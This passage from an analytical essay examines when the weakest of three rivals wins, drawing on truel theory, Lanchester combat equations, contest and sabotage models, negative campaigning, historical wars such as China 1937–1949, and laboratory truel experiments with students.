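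C wins slightly more often than the 37 percent it gets without return fire, but here it wins mostly because A and B kill each other in the same exchange. This happens in 35.3 percent of truels and leaves C the winner without a duel. C wins a duel in only another 4.6 percent.

Double kills are common only among good shots. When A, B and C hit with 10, 8 and 6.5 percent of their shots, Archetti gives their chances of winning as 0.315, 0.306 and 0.339. C is still the favourite, but without return fire it would win 42.6 percent of the time. At this level of accuracy, C loses more from the risk of attacking A than it gains from A and B killing each other.

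These figures assume that the players keep their old targets. Archetti found that full return fire leaves a player indifferent about which opponent to attack, and concluded that the slightest advantage to the attacker would restore the usual preference for the stronger one. But he considered a player who fights one opponent and then the other without a break. In a truel, a player who survives an exchange may be able to sit out the next one while the other two fight. This makes survival more valuable, which is a reason to attack the weaker opponent, because the attacker is more likely to survive.

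If everyone follows Archetti's rule and it is B's turn, B wins 7.3 percent of the time by attacking A and 9.4 percent by attacking C. Once B switches, A also does better by attacking C. In the only stable result, A and B both attack C, who must then beat them one after the other and wins 1.9 percent of the time. Full return fire therefore removes C's protection, but if targets shoot back with a tenth of their usual accuracy, all three players still prefer to attack the strongest opponent.

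### Better defences and stray shots

Archetti also considered players whose skill protects them. A player with marksmanship x hits one with marksmanship y with probability x − δy, where δ measures how much protection skill provides. He gives only the formulas, and the figures here come from applying them to the same three players. If δ is 0.1, C remains the favourite by less than a percentage point. If δ is 0.2, A leads with 37.5 percent and C comes last with 30 percent. C still does better than its 22 percent strength share because A and B continue to attack each other, but it now has more trouble hitting either of them.

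Stray shots hurt C too. If some hits land on the wrong opponent, C loses exactly as much as it would if players mistook the weaker opponent for the stronger one equally often, because C is hit just as often either way.

| Rules, with marksmanship 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 | A wins | B wins | C wins | Nobody wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shooting is free | 29.6% | 33.3% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Full return fire, everyone attacks the strongest | 19.0% | 19.6% | 39.9% | 21.5% |
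| Full return fire, A and B attack C, C attacks B | 44.7% | 21.4% | 1.9% | 32.0% |
| Skill gives protection, δ = 0.2 | 37.5% | 32.5% | 30.0% | 0% |
| One shot in four goes astray | 37.0% | 33.3% | 29.6% | 0% |

### Three gladiators

In all these versions, a player is either unharmed or out of the contest. Attrition, the gradual loss of strength through fighting, gives the weakest player another way to win.

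Three gladiators have strengths of 3, 4 and 5. In each fight the weaker one dies, and the stronger one loses as much strength as the victim had. Whoever stays out of the first fight wins. If the two strongest fight first, the winner has a strength of 1 left and loses to the gladiator with 3. If the strongest fights the weakest, the winner has 2 left and loses to the gladiator with 4. If the two weakest fight, the winner has 1 left and loses to the gladiator with 5.

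The gladiator who moves first has to fight and therefore cannot win, but it chooses which of the other two wins. If the first to move and its opponent are both chosen at random, each gladiator wins a third of the time. The weakest has a quarter of the total strength, so its chance of winning is 1.33 times its share of strength, while the strongest's chance is 0.8 times its share.

Even a small prize for second place changes this. If 4 moves first, it now prefers to fight 3, which it can beat, and 5 wins. The other two still have no reason to prefer one opponent to the other. If they choose at random, the weakest gladiator's chance of winning falls to one sixth, which is less than its share.

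The bystander always wins here because no gladiator is as strong as the other two combined. With a strength of 8 instead of 5, the strongest could beat both of the others and have 1 left.

### Lanchester's equations

Gladiators lose strength one for one. Armies may not, because a larger army also does more damage while the fight lasts. In 1916 the engineer Frederick Lanchester described this with a pair of equations, which MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, explains with a red army of R units and a green army of G units. Each red unit destroys r green units in a given time, and each green unit destroys g red units:

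dR/dt = −gG and dG/dt = −rR.

The left-hand sides are the rates at which the two armies change in size. As they fight, rR² and gG² both fall at the rate 2rgRG, so the difference between them,

rR² − gG²,

stays the same throughout the battle. If it is positive, green must run out of units first, and if it is negative, red must. This is Lanchester's square law. An army's fighting strength is its effectiveness per unit multiplied by the square of its numbers.

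Enemies are much easier to beat one at a time. MacKay gives an example in which red has twice as many units as green, but each green unit is three times as effective. If everyone fights at once, red wins, because doubling its numbers multiplies its fighting strength by four. But if green can fight the two halves of the red army one after the other, green wins with about 58 percent of its units left.

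The law also gives the number of survivors. If both armies are equally effective and x units fight a smaller force of y, the winner ends with

√(x² − y²)

units. Slavík and Švígler (2026), in *Optimal Allocation in Combat Models with Multiple Battlefields*, derive the general formula for armies that differ in effectiveness. An army of 100 that destroys an army of 80 has 60 units left, not 20. The winner loses fewer units than it destroys because the enemy's fire weakens as the battle goes on.

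### When a bystander can beat the survivor

Now suppose a third force of z units waits until the other two have finished. It beats the survivor if z² is greater than the square of the survivor's size, which means

x² − y² < z².

With forces of 100, 95 and 20, the survivor of the fight between the two larger armies has about 31 units left and defeats the bystander. If the second army has 98 units instead, about three percent more, the survivor has 19.9 units left and the bystander wins with 2 remaining.

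The left-hand side equals (x − y)(x + y), so the gap between the two larger forces must be less than z²/(x + y). Halving the bystander's size cuts the allowed gap to about a quarter.

Some fights follow a linear law instead, under which the survivor has x − y units left and the bystander wins if x − y is less than z. MacKay mentions hand-to-hand fighting, where a larger army cannot use all its men at once, and artillery fired blindly into an area, which hits less often as the targets become sparser. The gladiators follow the linear law too.

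| Bystander's size, if the largest force has 100 | Largest gap between the rivals, square law | Largest gap, linear law |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.4 | 50 |
| 20 | 2.0 | 20 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 10 |
| 5 | 0.13 | 5 |
| 1 | 0.005 | 1 |

Suppose the largest force has 100 units, the bystander has 20, and the middle force is equally likely to have any number in between. The bystander has, on average, 11 percent of the total strength. If it waits while the other two fight, it wins 25 percent of the time under the linear law, more than double its share, but only 2.5 percent of the time under the square law, less than a quarter of its share.

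More effective units can make up for small numbers under the square law too, but they need a larger advantage than under the linear law. A bystander with 20 units beats the survivor of the battle between 100 and 95 if each of its units is more than 2.44 times as effective as an enemy unit.

It is unclear which law real battles follow. MacKay reports that Lanchester's equations do not fit the records of large battles well, and that good records tend to describe a series of small engagements instead of one continuous battle. A more flexible version replaces the squares with a power estimated from the data, but the estimates vary enormously from battle to battle. One analysis of many battles implies a power of about 0.7, at which a bystander of 20 would beat the survivor as long as the middle force had more than about 57 units. If that figure were reliable, small bystanders would do far better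 than under the square law.

### Rivals who can see the third force

The bystander condition assumes that the two larger forces fight to the end and ignore the third. With forces of 100, 98 and 20, the larger two would be foolish to do so. *The Attrition Dynamics of Multilateral War* (Kress, Lin and MacKay, 2018) models a war in which every side can divide its fire between its opponents and change the division at any time.

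For three sides, let x₁, x₂ and x₃ be their current sizes. The kill rate θ₂₁ is the number of side 1's units that each unit of side 2 destroys in a given time if it fires only at side 1. The fraction α₂₁ is the part of side 2's fire that it aims at side 1. The other symbols follow the same pattern. Side 1 then shrinks at the rate

dx₁/dt = −α₂₁θ₂₁x₂ − α₃₁θ₃₁x₃,

and there are matching equations for sides 2 and 3. Each side wants to end the war with as many units as possible and its enemies with as few as possible. Side 1 therefore tries to maximise

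V₁ = x₁(∞) − x₂(∞) − x₃(∞),

where ∞ marks the size of each side when the war is over.

Kress, Lin and MacKay proved that only two outcomes are possible in equilibrium. If one player is dominant, meaning it can defeat all the others combined, it wins. Otherwise, all players wear each other down to nothing. With three players and equal kill rates, a player is dominant if it has more units than the other two combined.

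The proof shows that whenever no side is dominant, the three sides can divide their fire so that they all shrink by the same percentage. For example, if the forces are 100, 95 and 20 with equal kill rates, the largest can aim 95 of its units at the second and 5 at the smallest. The second can aim 80 at the largest and 15 at the smallest, while the smallest aims all 20 at the largest. Each side then faces as many attackers as it has units, so the sides' relative sizes never change.

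Many other divisions have the same effect, but in all of them 20 units fire on the smallest side. That is exactly its share of the fire, whereas in a truel no one fires at the weakest player.

The sides do not have to keep the balance at every moment, because if one comes close to dominance, the other two turn all their fire on it and prevent it from winning. An alliance to destroy the smallest side first is also risky, because the smallest can divide its fire as it dies so that its two enemies end up exactly matched and then destroy each other. Kress, Lin and MacKay doubt that anyone could be this precise in practice, since a small accident would leave one of the two able to win. They think all sides would more likely stay well away from the point where one becomes dominant.

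The result also holds under the linear law, with more than three sides, and after small errors or reinforcements, but it depends on the assumption that a side that cannot win prefers everyone's destruction to a rival's victory and will spend its last units to bring it about. A player who is going to lose a truel has no such preference. The model also gives the sides no option to cease fire. Annihilation is gradual. Each side loses a fixed percentage of its remaining units in each period, so the smallest side lasts as long as the largest but never becomes more likely to win.

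### Sides that care only about their present losses

Kress, Lin and MacKay recovered something much closer to a truel by changing the objective. If each side wants only to slow its own losses as quickly as possible, it should fire at the opponent whose units individually do it the most damage, because destroying one of those units slows its losses the most.

Suppose three sides have kill rates θ₁ > θ₂ > θ₃, and each side's rate is the same against either opponent. If sides 1 and 2 are fighting each other, neither has a reason to turn on side 3, whose units are less dangerous. Side 3 is indifferent between them, so this arrangement, in which no one fires at side 3, is stable.

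If the sides adjust their fire gradually, other arrangements are also stable. Sides 1 and 3 may fight each other while side 2 divides its fire between them, but fewer starting points lead there. Sides 2 and 3 may also fight each other while side 1 keeps its fire finely balanced between them, but only if θ₂ and θ₃ together exceed θ₁. The weakest side is therefore usually spared, but from some starting points it comes under attack.

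"Weakest" here means the least effective per unit, not the fewest units. Under the square law, having a fifth of the units is a much greater handicap than having units a fifth as effective. Suppose all three sides have 100 units, with kill rates of 1, 0.95 and 0.2. If the first two fight to the end, the winner has 22 units left. Side 3 then beats it and keeps 87 units. If instead all units were equally effective and the sides had 100, 95 and 20 of them, side 3 would lose to the winner of the first fight.

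MacKay's lecture on the model attributes the difference between the two results entirely to "the choice of the objective function". Sides that think ahead to the end of the war fire at the weakest, while sides that react to their present injuries mostly do not. Looking ahead has the opposite effect in the truel, where it leads A and B to leave C alone. They can do this because whichever of them eliminates the other loses no strength in the process.

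### A small share of the fire

Governments and armies may be slow to change their priorities. *Lanchester model for three-way combat* (Kress, Caulkins and colleagues, 2018) assumes that each side decides at the start how to divide its fire between its two opponents, and changes that division only when one of them is gone.

The result then depends on the starting sizes in a complicated way. Kress, Caulkins and colleagues mapped three kinds of starting position for a given side: those from which it wins whatever it does, those from which it wins only by dividing its fire well, and those from which it cannot win but can decide who does. In one example, two sides hate each other so much that each aims 90 percent of its fire at the other. From some starting positions, the third side, like the gladiator who moves first, can choose which of them wins by shifting its fire from one to the other.

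Their results also show that a third side can benefit from another side's weapons. When side 1 becomes more effective against side 0, it improves its own prospects at first. If the increase is large enough, side 2 gains almost as much as side 1 from any further improvement.

The same equations give a condition for how much of its rivals' fire a small force can survive. Suppose two equal rivals have x units each, and each aims a fraction d of its fire at a third force of z units. The third force divides its own fire evenly, and all units are equally effective. If z = 2dx, all three forces shrink at the same proportional rate. The third force outlives both rivals if z is larger than 2dx, and dies first if z is smaller.

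A force one-fifth the size of each rival is destroyed first if the rivals aim more than 10 percent of their fire at it. For a force one-hundredth their size, the limit is half a percent. Exactly matched rivals are the best case for a bystander, and even then a very small one survives only if they ignore it almost completely.

The weakest army loses all protection when nobody can aim. In *A Generalization of Lanchester's Model of Warfare*, Cangiotti, Capolli and Sensi (2021) studied armies that bombard each other blindly, each dividing its effort evenly among all its opponents. They proved that the army with the greatest initial strength (its numbers multiplied by its effectiveness) always wins. With forces of 100, 98 and 20, the smallest army could easily defeat the survivor under the linear law if it stayed out while the other two fought, but it has no chance if all three fight each other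 from the start.

### Wars with three or more sides

Kress, Lin and MacKay wrote with Syria in mind, where the Assad government, the Free Syrian Army, Kurdish militias, the Islamic State and Jabhat al-Nusra were all fighting one another. They speculated that the war would continue towards mutual destruction unless the parties reached an agreement or an outside power made one of them dominant. They thought Russia's support might make Assad dominant.

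For some years it seemed to have done so. But in December 2024, rebels led by Hayat Tahrir al-Sham overthrew Assad while Russia and his other allies were weakened or occupied by wars elsewhere. The group grew out of Jabhat al-Nusra, which was never the strongest side. Its victory fits the idea of a weaker side outlasting exhausted rivals better than it fits mutual annihilation, although Turkey's presence in the north also helped shield it.

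Kersmo's *When the Weak Survives Taking Advantage of Rivalry Between Stronger Opponents* applies the truel to Ethiopia, Eritrea and the Tigray People's Liberation Front (TPLF). The TPLF fought alongside Eritrean rebels against the Ethiopian government until 1991, and then used Ethiopia's resources against Eritrea. Kersmo argues that the TPLF lost its protection when the two countries made peace in 2018, and that its chances of survival would be extremely low while the peace lasted. The comparison is strained, because the TPLF led Ethiopia's ruling coalition for most of this period and was hardly the weakest player. It also survived the war that followed, under a 2022 agreement that required it to disarm.

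### The Chinese Communists, 1937 to 1949

The Chinese Communists were much more clearly the weakest of three. When Japan launched its full-scale invasion in 1937, the Communists' main army had an authorised strength of 45,000 men, while the Nationalist government under Chiang Kai-shek had well over a million. The two Chinese parties had agreed to resist Japan together, but each expected to fight the other eventually.

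In April 1945, Mao Zedong told a party congress that the Communists had 910,000 regular soldiers and 2.2 million militia, in areas inhabited by 95.5 million people. He had reason to exaggerate, but nobody doubts that the Communists had grown enormously. Four years later, they ruled mainland China.

The Chinese Communists' losses before the Japanese invasion support the view that the war protected them. Nationalist armies drove them from their main base in southern China in 1934. Some 86,000 people set out on the retreat known as the Long March, and fewer than 10,000 reached the northwest with Mao a year later. The Nationalist army had no larger war to fight at the time, and it came close to destroying them.

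The protection was never complete. In the second half of 1940, the Communists attacked railways and Japanese posts across northern China in what they called the Hundred Regiments Offensive. Japan responded with brutal campaigns against their territory, and by the party's own estimates the population under its control fell from 44 million to 25 million. In January 1941, Nationalist troops destroyed a Communist column of about 9,000 men. Both stronger parties turned on the weakest once it looked dangerous, much as a growing fourth player in a truel becomes a target.

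The Communists recovered as Japan moved troops elsewhere. In 1944 Japan sent about half a million men through central and southern China in the Ichigo offensive. The Nationalists suffered hundreds of thousands of casualties and lost some of their richest provinces. Communist forces expanded behind the Japanese lines.

But the bystander condition does not explain the Communists' victory. Japan surrendered because of its defeats by the United States and the Soviet Union, and the Nationalists still had by far the larger Chinese army. The usual estimates for the middle of 1946 give them 4.3 million men and the Communists 1.27 million. If soldiers on both sides had been equally effective, the Nationalists would have won under both the linear and square laws, with 4.1 million men left under the square law. To fight them to a draw, each Communist soldier would have had to be 3.4 times as effective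 as a Nationalist soldier under the linear law, and more than 11 times as effective under the square law.

Eight years of war had not reduced the number of Nationalist soldiers, because conscription replaced the losses. But the war had killed many of the best officers, destroyed many of the best units, ruined the government's finances and set off runaway inflation. A count of troops at that point shows neither this damage nor the growth of the Communist army that followed. The Communists recruited peasants and took captured soldiers into their own ranks, and Lanchester's equations don't account for prisoners who change sides. By the middle of 1948, estimates put the Nationalists at 3.65 million soldiers and the Communists at 2.8 million.

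Historians disagree about how much of this the Japanese invasion caused. Chalmers Johnson argued in *Peasant Nationalism and Communist Power* (1962) that the invasion was decisive, because the occupation drove peasants to the party organising resistance in the countryside. Mark Selden, in *The Yenan Way in Revolutionary China* (1971), gave more weight to the Communists' policies, such as lower rents, fairer taxes and village participation in government. Lloyd Eastman stressed the weaknesses of the Nationalist regime in *Seeds of Destruction* (1984). Odd Arne Westad argued in *Decisive Encounters* (2003) that the outcome was still open in 1945 and that Chiang's later mistakes did much to decide it.

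Johnson's account is closest to a truel, but even there the Communists gained mainly because the war let them grow, not because their rivals destroyed each other. Selden's explanation must account for the disaster of 1934, when years of radical land reform had not been enough to save the Communists from an enemy that could concentrate on them. Westad's argument concerns a later stage, when the Communists were already strong enough to benefit from Chiang's mistakes.

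The Soviet Union also affected the result by occupying Manchuria in August 1945, which allowed the Communists to establish themselves there and obtain large stocks of Japanese weapons. The United States meanwhile armed the Nationalists and flew their troops north. The war between Japan and the Nationalists probably saved the Communists and let them become a serious contender, but it does not by itself explain their victory over a much larger army.

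## Contests in which players choose both effort and target

Lanchester's armies start with a given strength and use all of it. Firms, candidates and lobbyists choose how much to spend, and a weak one may decide the prize is not worth much effort. Economists call this a contest if nobody gets their spending back, win or lose.

A contest success function is the formula that turns everyone's effort into chances of winning. In the general definition that Chowdhury and Gürtler (2015) give in *Sabotage in Contests*, a player's own effort never lowers its chance and a rival's effort never raises it. The best-known version is the ratio form, which the economist Gordon Tullock made popular in 1980. If a player's effort is e and everyone's effort adds up to E, the player wins with probability

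p = e/E.

### When effort is a choice

If A, B and C put in efforts of 4, 3 and 2, they win with probabilities of 44, 33 and 22 percent. Each probability equals the player's share of the total strength, and these shares are the same as for the players who hit with 80, 60 and 40 percent of their shots.

Now let the players choose their effort. The prize is worth 1, and one unit of money buys A four units of effort, B three and C two. One more unit of effort raises a player's chance by about (1 − p)/E, so each player keeps spending until this equals the cost of a unit, which is 1/4 for A, 1/3 for B and 1/2 for C. The three chances add up to 1, so adding the three conditions gives 2/E = 13/12. Total effort is therefore 24/13, and the players win with probabilities

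7/13, 5/13 and 1/13.

C now wins only 7.7 percent of the time, about a third of its share. It pays more for the same effort, so it buys much less. A and B each spend about a quarter of the prize's value, while C spends 7 percent. If C's money bought less than about 1.7 units of effort, it would not compete at all.

When A exerts more effort in this contest, the chances of B and C fall by the same percentage, so A cannot target B without also hurting C. To produce the truel's effect, players must also be able to choose whom they target.

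### Adding attacks to the contest

Suppose the efforts are again fixed at 4 for A, 3 for B and 2 for C, and each player simultaneously makes one attack that destroys 30 percent of a chosen opponent's effort. A player's odds of winning are the ratio of its own effort to its rivals' combined effort, so each player attacks its stronger rival, where 30 percent is a larger amount. A attacks B, and both B and C attack A. A is left with 1.96 units of effort and B with 2.1, while C still has 2.

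C's chance of winning rises from 22 to 33 percent, which is 1.49 times its share. C is now more likely to win than A, though it is not quite the favourite.

| Efforts of 4, 3 and 2 | A wins | B wins | C wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attacks | 44.4% | 33.3% | 22.2% |
| Only B attacks, giving up 10 percent of its effort | 37.3% | 36.0% | 26.7% |
| All attack their strongest opponent, destroying 30 percent | 32.3% | 34.7% | 33.0% |
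| All attack their strongest opponent, destroying 40 percent | 27.5% | 34.4% | 38.2% |

At 40 percent, C is the favourite, but the game also has a second equilibrium, in which A attacks C, C attacks B and B attacks A. Everyone then loses the same percentage, and each player's chance of winning again equals its share of the total strength. Truels with simultaneous fire have the same weakness.

If an attack destroyed a fixed amount of a rival's effort instead of a percentage, players would not care which rival they attacked, because only their rivals' combined effort matters to them.

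Attacks usually take resources, so suppose an attacker must give up part of its own effort. Attacking improves the attacker's chances if it destroys a larger percentage of the rivals' combined effort than the attacker gives up of its own. If an attacker must give up 10 percent, all three players still attack, and their chances do not change because they all lose the same percentage. If it must give up 25 percent, nobody attacks and C's chance returns to 22 percent.

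An attack on one rival also helps every other rival. If only B attacks, using 10 percent of its own effort to do so, B gains 2.7 percentage points and C gains 4.4. This makes attacks less attractive as the number of contestants grows. Among equal players, destroying 30 percent of one rival's effort removes 30 percent of the opposition in a duel, 15 percent with three players, 10 percent with four and 7.5 percent with five. If the attack uses 10 percent of the attacker's effort, it benefits the attacker with three players but hurts the attacker with five. Chowdhury and Gürtler credit Kai Konrad with pointing out this effect in 2000.

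### Targeted competition over time

In the example, each player attacks once. In *Selective Competition* (2009), Dubovik and Parakhonyak modelled three players who fight continuously and can change targets at any time. They later applied the model to drug wars in *Drugs, guns, and targeted competition* (2014).

The players' powers add up to 1, and each player divides all of its power between its two opponents. Each pair of players fights on its own front, where both earn income. The more power the two commit there, the less each unit earns. Power also moves from the player who commits less on a front to the one who commits more, at speed k. Everyone starts with less than 40 percent of the total. When someone reaches 40 percent, the game ends and the strongest player takes a final prize.

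Short-sighted players, who care only about current income, commit slightly more power against their weaker opponent, because that front is less crowded. A player with power x then gains power at the rate

(9k/5)(x − 1/3).

Anyone above a third grows and anyone below a third shrinks, so the strongest player wins.

Dubovik and Parakhonyak proved that if the players are patient, discounting future income at a rate below 4k/3, there is an equilibrium in which each instead fights its stronger opponent harder, and all three each end up with a third of the power.

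When the players have 38, 33 and 29 percent of the power, short-sighted opponents commit about 30 points of power against the strongest player and 37 against the weakest. Opponents who hardly discount the future commit 43 against the strongest and 24 against the weakest.

The two weaker players need no agreement or threat of punishment, because their choices depend only on the current distribution of power. If they fought each other for a quick gain, the strongest player would reach 40 percent and their income would stop.

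Foresight had the opposite effect in the many-sided wars that Kress, Lin and MacKay studied, where sides that looked ahead aimed some of their fire at the weakest. Those sides preferred everyone's destruction to a rival's victory, whereas in the contest discussed here every player earns income for as long as the contest lasts.

The weakest player draws level with the others but never takes the lead. If it starts with just over 20 percent, it can finish with 1.67 times its original share. Dubovik and Parakhonyak do not show that this is the only equilibrium, and the 40 percent limit excludes contests in which one player is already far ahead.

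### Sabotage among colleagues

Employees who compete for a promotion can work harder or hold back a rival, for example by withholding information. Economists call the second option sabotage. Chen (2003), in *Sabotage in Promotion Tournaments*, found that more capable employees face more sabotage.

Münster (2006), in *Selection Tournaments, Sabotage, and Participation*, analyzed how choosing both effort and target affects the chances of winning. Each contestant's output is what it produces, minus what its rivals destroy, plus luck, and the highest output wins. The contestants know each other's abilities and choose their work and sabotage at the same time.

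A contestant has to beat every rival to win, so contestants sabotage the strongest one first. Sabotaging a weak rival is mostly wasted effort, because the contestant would probably have beaten that rival anyway and may still lose to the strong one.

In the simplest version, each unit of sabotage destroys one unit of output and takes the same effort whoever the victim is. If every contestant sabotages all the others, they must all have the same chance of winning. Otherwise, somebody could do better with no extra effort by moving a unit of sabotage from a rival with a poor chance to one with a good chance.

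In Münster's example, two able contestants compete with a weaker one whose costs are up to 2.5 times as high, and all three are equally likely to win if luck plays a large enough part. At the limit of 2.5, each able contestant produces 1 unit and loses 0.6 to sabotage, while the weaker one produces 0.4 and loses nothing. All three are left with 0.4, so the weaker one wins a third of the time although it produces only a sixth of the total output.

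If one contestant is able and the other two are weaker, all three can be equal only if the weaker two's costs are at most 1.6 times as high, because two weak saboteurs can destroy less. With nine able contestants and one weak one, the limit is about 1.14. Above these limits, sabotage narrows the gap but doesn't close it. It never reverses the order in this model, so the weakest contestant can catch up but cannot become the favourite.

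Chen's model does not produce exactly equal chances, because the harm from one more attack depends on how much sabotage the victim already suffers. Münster assumed that every attack does its full damage regardless of how many others there are.

In the example with costs of 2.5, the able contestants each spend 2.5 times as much as the weak one for the same chance of promotion. Münster concluded that the ablest candidates may therefore choose not to compete, leaving the firm to promote one of the least able.

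A weak contestant loses its protection if it is also easier to harm, like a newcomer who depends on colleagues for information. When the same amount of sabotage harms some contestants more than others, the most vulnerable contestant is the least likely to win, however good its work is.

The number of prizes can also affect whom contestants target. If everyone except the last-placed contestant wins a prize, each contestant needs only one rival to finish behind them, and the weakest is the easiest to keep there. Chowdhury and Gürtler report that contestants then sabotage those of low ability. Huang, Hsueh and Zhao (2024), in *Selection Efficiency in Multiple-Prize Tournaments with Sabotage*, likewise found that offering several prizes can lead contestants to sabotage weaker opponents and can help a firm identify its best people. In a random-order truel, however, a prize for the runner-up did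 not change whom the players targeted.

### Three candidates in an election

In *Modeling Negative Campaigning* (Skaperdas and Grofman, 1995), candidates simultaneously divide their resources between praising themselves and attacking rivals. Praise wins over voters, while an attack makes some of the target's supporters stay at home. With two candidates, the front-runner attacks less than the opponent.

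With three candidates, none attacks the weaker of its two opponents, and a candidate who is far behind attacks no one. The trailing candidate has the same protection as C in a truel but is not necessarily likely to win.

In *Victory by the Weakest*, Richman (2020) looked for conditions under which the weakest candidate wins. In his model, the candidates have fixed budgets and care only about finishing first.

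For example, suppose three candidates, A, B and C, have the support of 38, 35 and 27 percent of voters. A can use its budget to take 20 points from a rival or add 10 to its own support. B can take 18 or add 9, and C can take 12 or add 6. If A and B attack each other while C praises itself, they finish with 20, 15 and 33 percent, and the remaining 32 percent of voters support nobody.

A cannot win by changing only its own plan. If A attacks C instead, B wins with 35 percent. If A praises itself, it reaches only 30 percent and B still wins. B is in the same position, because A wins if B stops attacking it. Mixing attacks and praise helps neither of them.

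Each leader therefore loses whatever it does and can only choose which opponent wins, so it has no reason to stop attacking the other leader and no reason to continue. If A even slightly preferred a win by B to a win by C, it would stop attacking B, and C would lose. C can win in this model, but its victory is much less secure than its advantage in a truel, where A and B each improve their own chances by attacking the other.

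Richman also found, contrary to Skaperdas and Grofman, that the third-placed candidate can attack the leader and win when attacks work much better than praise.

He opens with the 2009 Democratic primary for governor of Virginia. Creigh Deeds was third in the polls and had less money than his two rivals, one of whom began a negative campaign against the other. Deeds won, which fits the theory, but he also received a late endorsement from the Washington Post, so the negative campaign may not have been decisive.

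### Evidence from elections

Gandhi, Iorio and Urban (2016), in *Negative Advertising and Political Competition*, tested whether candidates attack less when other rivals would also benefit. They studied 343 contested primaries for the US House, the Senate and governorships in 2002, 2004 and 2008. Campaigns broadcast almost 700,000 television advertisements in those years' primaries.

Advertisements that included an attack were 23 percentage points more common in two-candidate races than in larger ones, counting only candidates who won at least 10 percent of the vote. The gap was about 25 points after Gandhi and colleagues allowed for incumbency, the type of office, the candidates' experience and the time left before the vote. Advertisements that only attacked almost disappeared in races with five or more candidates.

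Gandhi and colleagues found that a rival answered the first attack with a negative advertisement in 51 percent of two-candidate races but in only 21 percent of three-candidate races, even though there were two rivals who might have answered. If larger races were cleaner simply because the candidates had an understanding not to attack each other, this difference should have vanished once somebody broke it.

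This is good evidence that bystanders' gains discourage attacks, although the data do not show whom the candidates attacked. The evidence also suggests a limit to the weakest candidate's advantage, since extra rivals reduce the fighting that would benefit that candidate.

Galasso, Nannicini and Nunnari (2023) measured the bystander's gain directly in an Italian experiment, described in *Positive spillovers from negative campaigning*. In 2015, they worked with volunteers for one of the challengers to the mayor of a medium-sized town. They randomly divided the town's 55 voting precincts into three groups. The volunteers went door to door with a positive message in one group and an attack on the mayor in another, and did not visit the third.

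The attack raised the vote share of the other main challenger, who was not involved, by 3.7 percentage points, or about 13 percent of that candidate's average share. It hurt the attacker, not the mayor. In a second experiment, which used invented candidates, voters judged the attacker less cooperative and more extreme.

A bystander can therefore gain from an attack that fails. In a truel, C gains because the shot removes a dangerous opponent, whereas here the bystander gained because the attacker damaged itself. The experiment covers one attack in one town. The candidate who gained had well over a quarter of the vote, so the result is better evidence that uninvolved candidates gain than that weak ones do.

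### Favourites in sport

Researchers can study sabotage in sports through records of fouls, which offices do not keep. Chowdhury and Gürtler describe a study by Loukas Balafoutas and two colleagues of the judo world championships of 2007 and 2009. Judo penalises moves that only hinder an opponent's attack. Such moves were more common among lower-ranked fighters and against higher-ranked ones. Before the 2009 championships, a rule change allowed each fighter one such move without a penalty, and the number of these moves rose, as one would expect.

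But a judo fighter has only one opponent, so the study cannot show that anyone chose to attack the favourite instead of someone else. A weaker fighter may simply have fewer other ways to win.

Alasdair Brown and Subhasish Chowdhury compared ordinary British horse races with handicap races, in which better horses carry more weight. The weights made the contestants more equal, reducing the top-ranked horse's chance of winning, but they also led to more sabotage, with jockeys more likely to bump or block other horses. This may be because a single foul is more likely to change the result of a close race.

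The clearest evidence on how players choose targets comes from birds. Male spotted bowerbirds build decorated twig structures, called bowers, to attract females, and wreck those of other males. When the biologist Joah Madden added unusually many berries to some bowers, rival males damaged them more. The berries made the bower look more attractive but did not change its owner, so the extra damage was a response to how strong a competitor he appeared to be.

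## Experiments with people and with language models

The weakest player's advantage in a truel depends on the other two aiming at each other. In the 1960s, psychologists who wanted a laboratory model of conflict among nuclear powers began to test whether people aim that way.

### Thousands of truels among students

For *Uelative Conflict*, Cole (1970) hired 24 male students at Michigan State University and divided them into eight groups of three. "Uelative" is his term for a conflict that at most one party can win. Every player began a game with 20 points. In each round, all three had to choose a target simultaneously, and each attack removed a fixed number of the target's points. The last player with any points left scored 100, and if the last players were eliminated together, nobody scored. In each group, whoever scored most over six hours of play earned double wages for that time.

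A player's strength was the number of points its attack removed. Cole used six patterns of strength, ranging from 6-6-6 to 11-6-1. The students sat behind partitions, and he kept changing who played which position, so they could not easily carry a grudge from one game to the next. The eight groups together played each pattern 624 times.

In the first round, people's choices mostly matched the theory. With the 8, 6, 4 pattern, which has the same proportions as marksmanship of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, A attacked B 86 percent of the time, B attacked A 88 percent of the time, and C attacked A 81 percent of the time. Players chose the stronger opponent more reliably when the gap between their two opponents was wider.

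| Points removed by A, B, C | First attacks on the stronger opponent by A, B, C | A wins | B wins | C wins | Nobody wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7, 6, 5 | 83%, 78%, 76% | 15% | 19% | 23% | 43% |
| 8, 6, 4 | 86%, 88%, 81% | 17% | 19% | 26% | 37% |
| 9, 6, 3 | 89%, 93%, 90% | 13% | 7% | 11% | 69% |
| 10, 6, 2 | 96%, 98%, 97% | 9% | 1% | 5% | 84% |
| 11, 6, 1 | 97%, 85%, 79% | 95% | 1% | 3% | 1% |

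C was the most frequent winner when the players were fairly close in strength, but it won more often than its strength share only with the 8, 6, 4 pattern, where that share was 22 percent. The main reason is that many games had no winner. Among games with a winner, C won about 41 percent with the first pattern, 42 with the second, 36 with the third and 33 with the fourth, well above its share each time.

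In the last pattern, a different kind of exception, A could not lose if it played sensibly, and B and C attacked each other more often than they had with 10, 6 and 2. Cole thought B and C were trying to finish a hopeless game quickly.

### Why the good aim did not last

If every player had always attacked the stronger opponent, C would have won every game with the first three unequal patterns. With 8, 6 and 4, for example, A loses 10 points in each of the first two rounds and is eliminated. B then has 4 points left to C's 20, and C's next attack eliminates B. With 10, 6 and 2, the same rule eliminates all three players, and with 11, 6 and 1, A wins.

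The last two predictions match the results, but the first three are far off because the players changed targets after one round. With 8, 6 and 4, A's attacks on B fell from 86 percent in the first round to 47 percent in the second, B's attacks on A fell from 88 to 54 percent, and C's attacks on A fell from 81 to 63 percent. With 10, 6 and 2, all three players still chose the stronger opponent more than 90 percent of the time.

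Cole suggested that the players found it hard to weigh both attack strength and points. After the first round, C had the weakest attack but usually the most points, because nobody had attacked it. He also suspected that late in the game, when any attack could eliminate any player, people who could not win tried to stop anyone else from winning. They were competing for a single bonus, so a rival's victory was worse for them than a game without a winner. He could not test this with his data.

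A and B also had a simpler reason to change targets. C was certain to win if they kept their original targets, so neither had anything to lose by switching. The switch need not have been a mistake. Larger armies in a war of attrition do something similar when they can see that a third force is waiting for them to exhaust each other.

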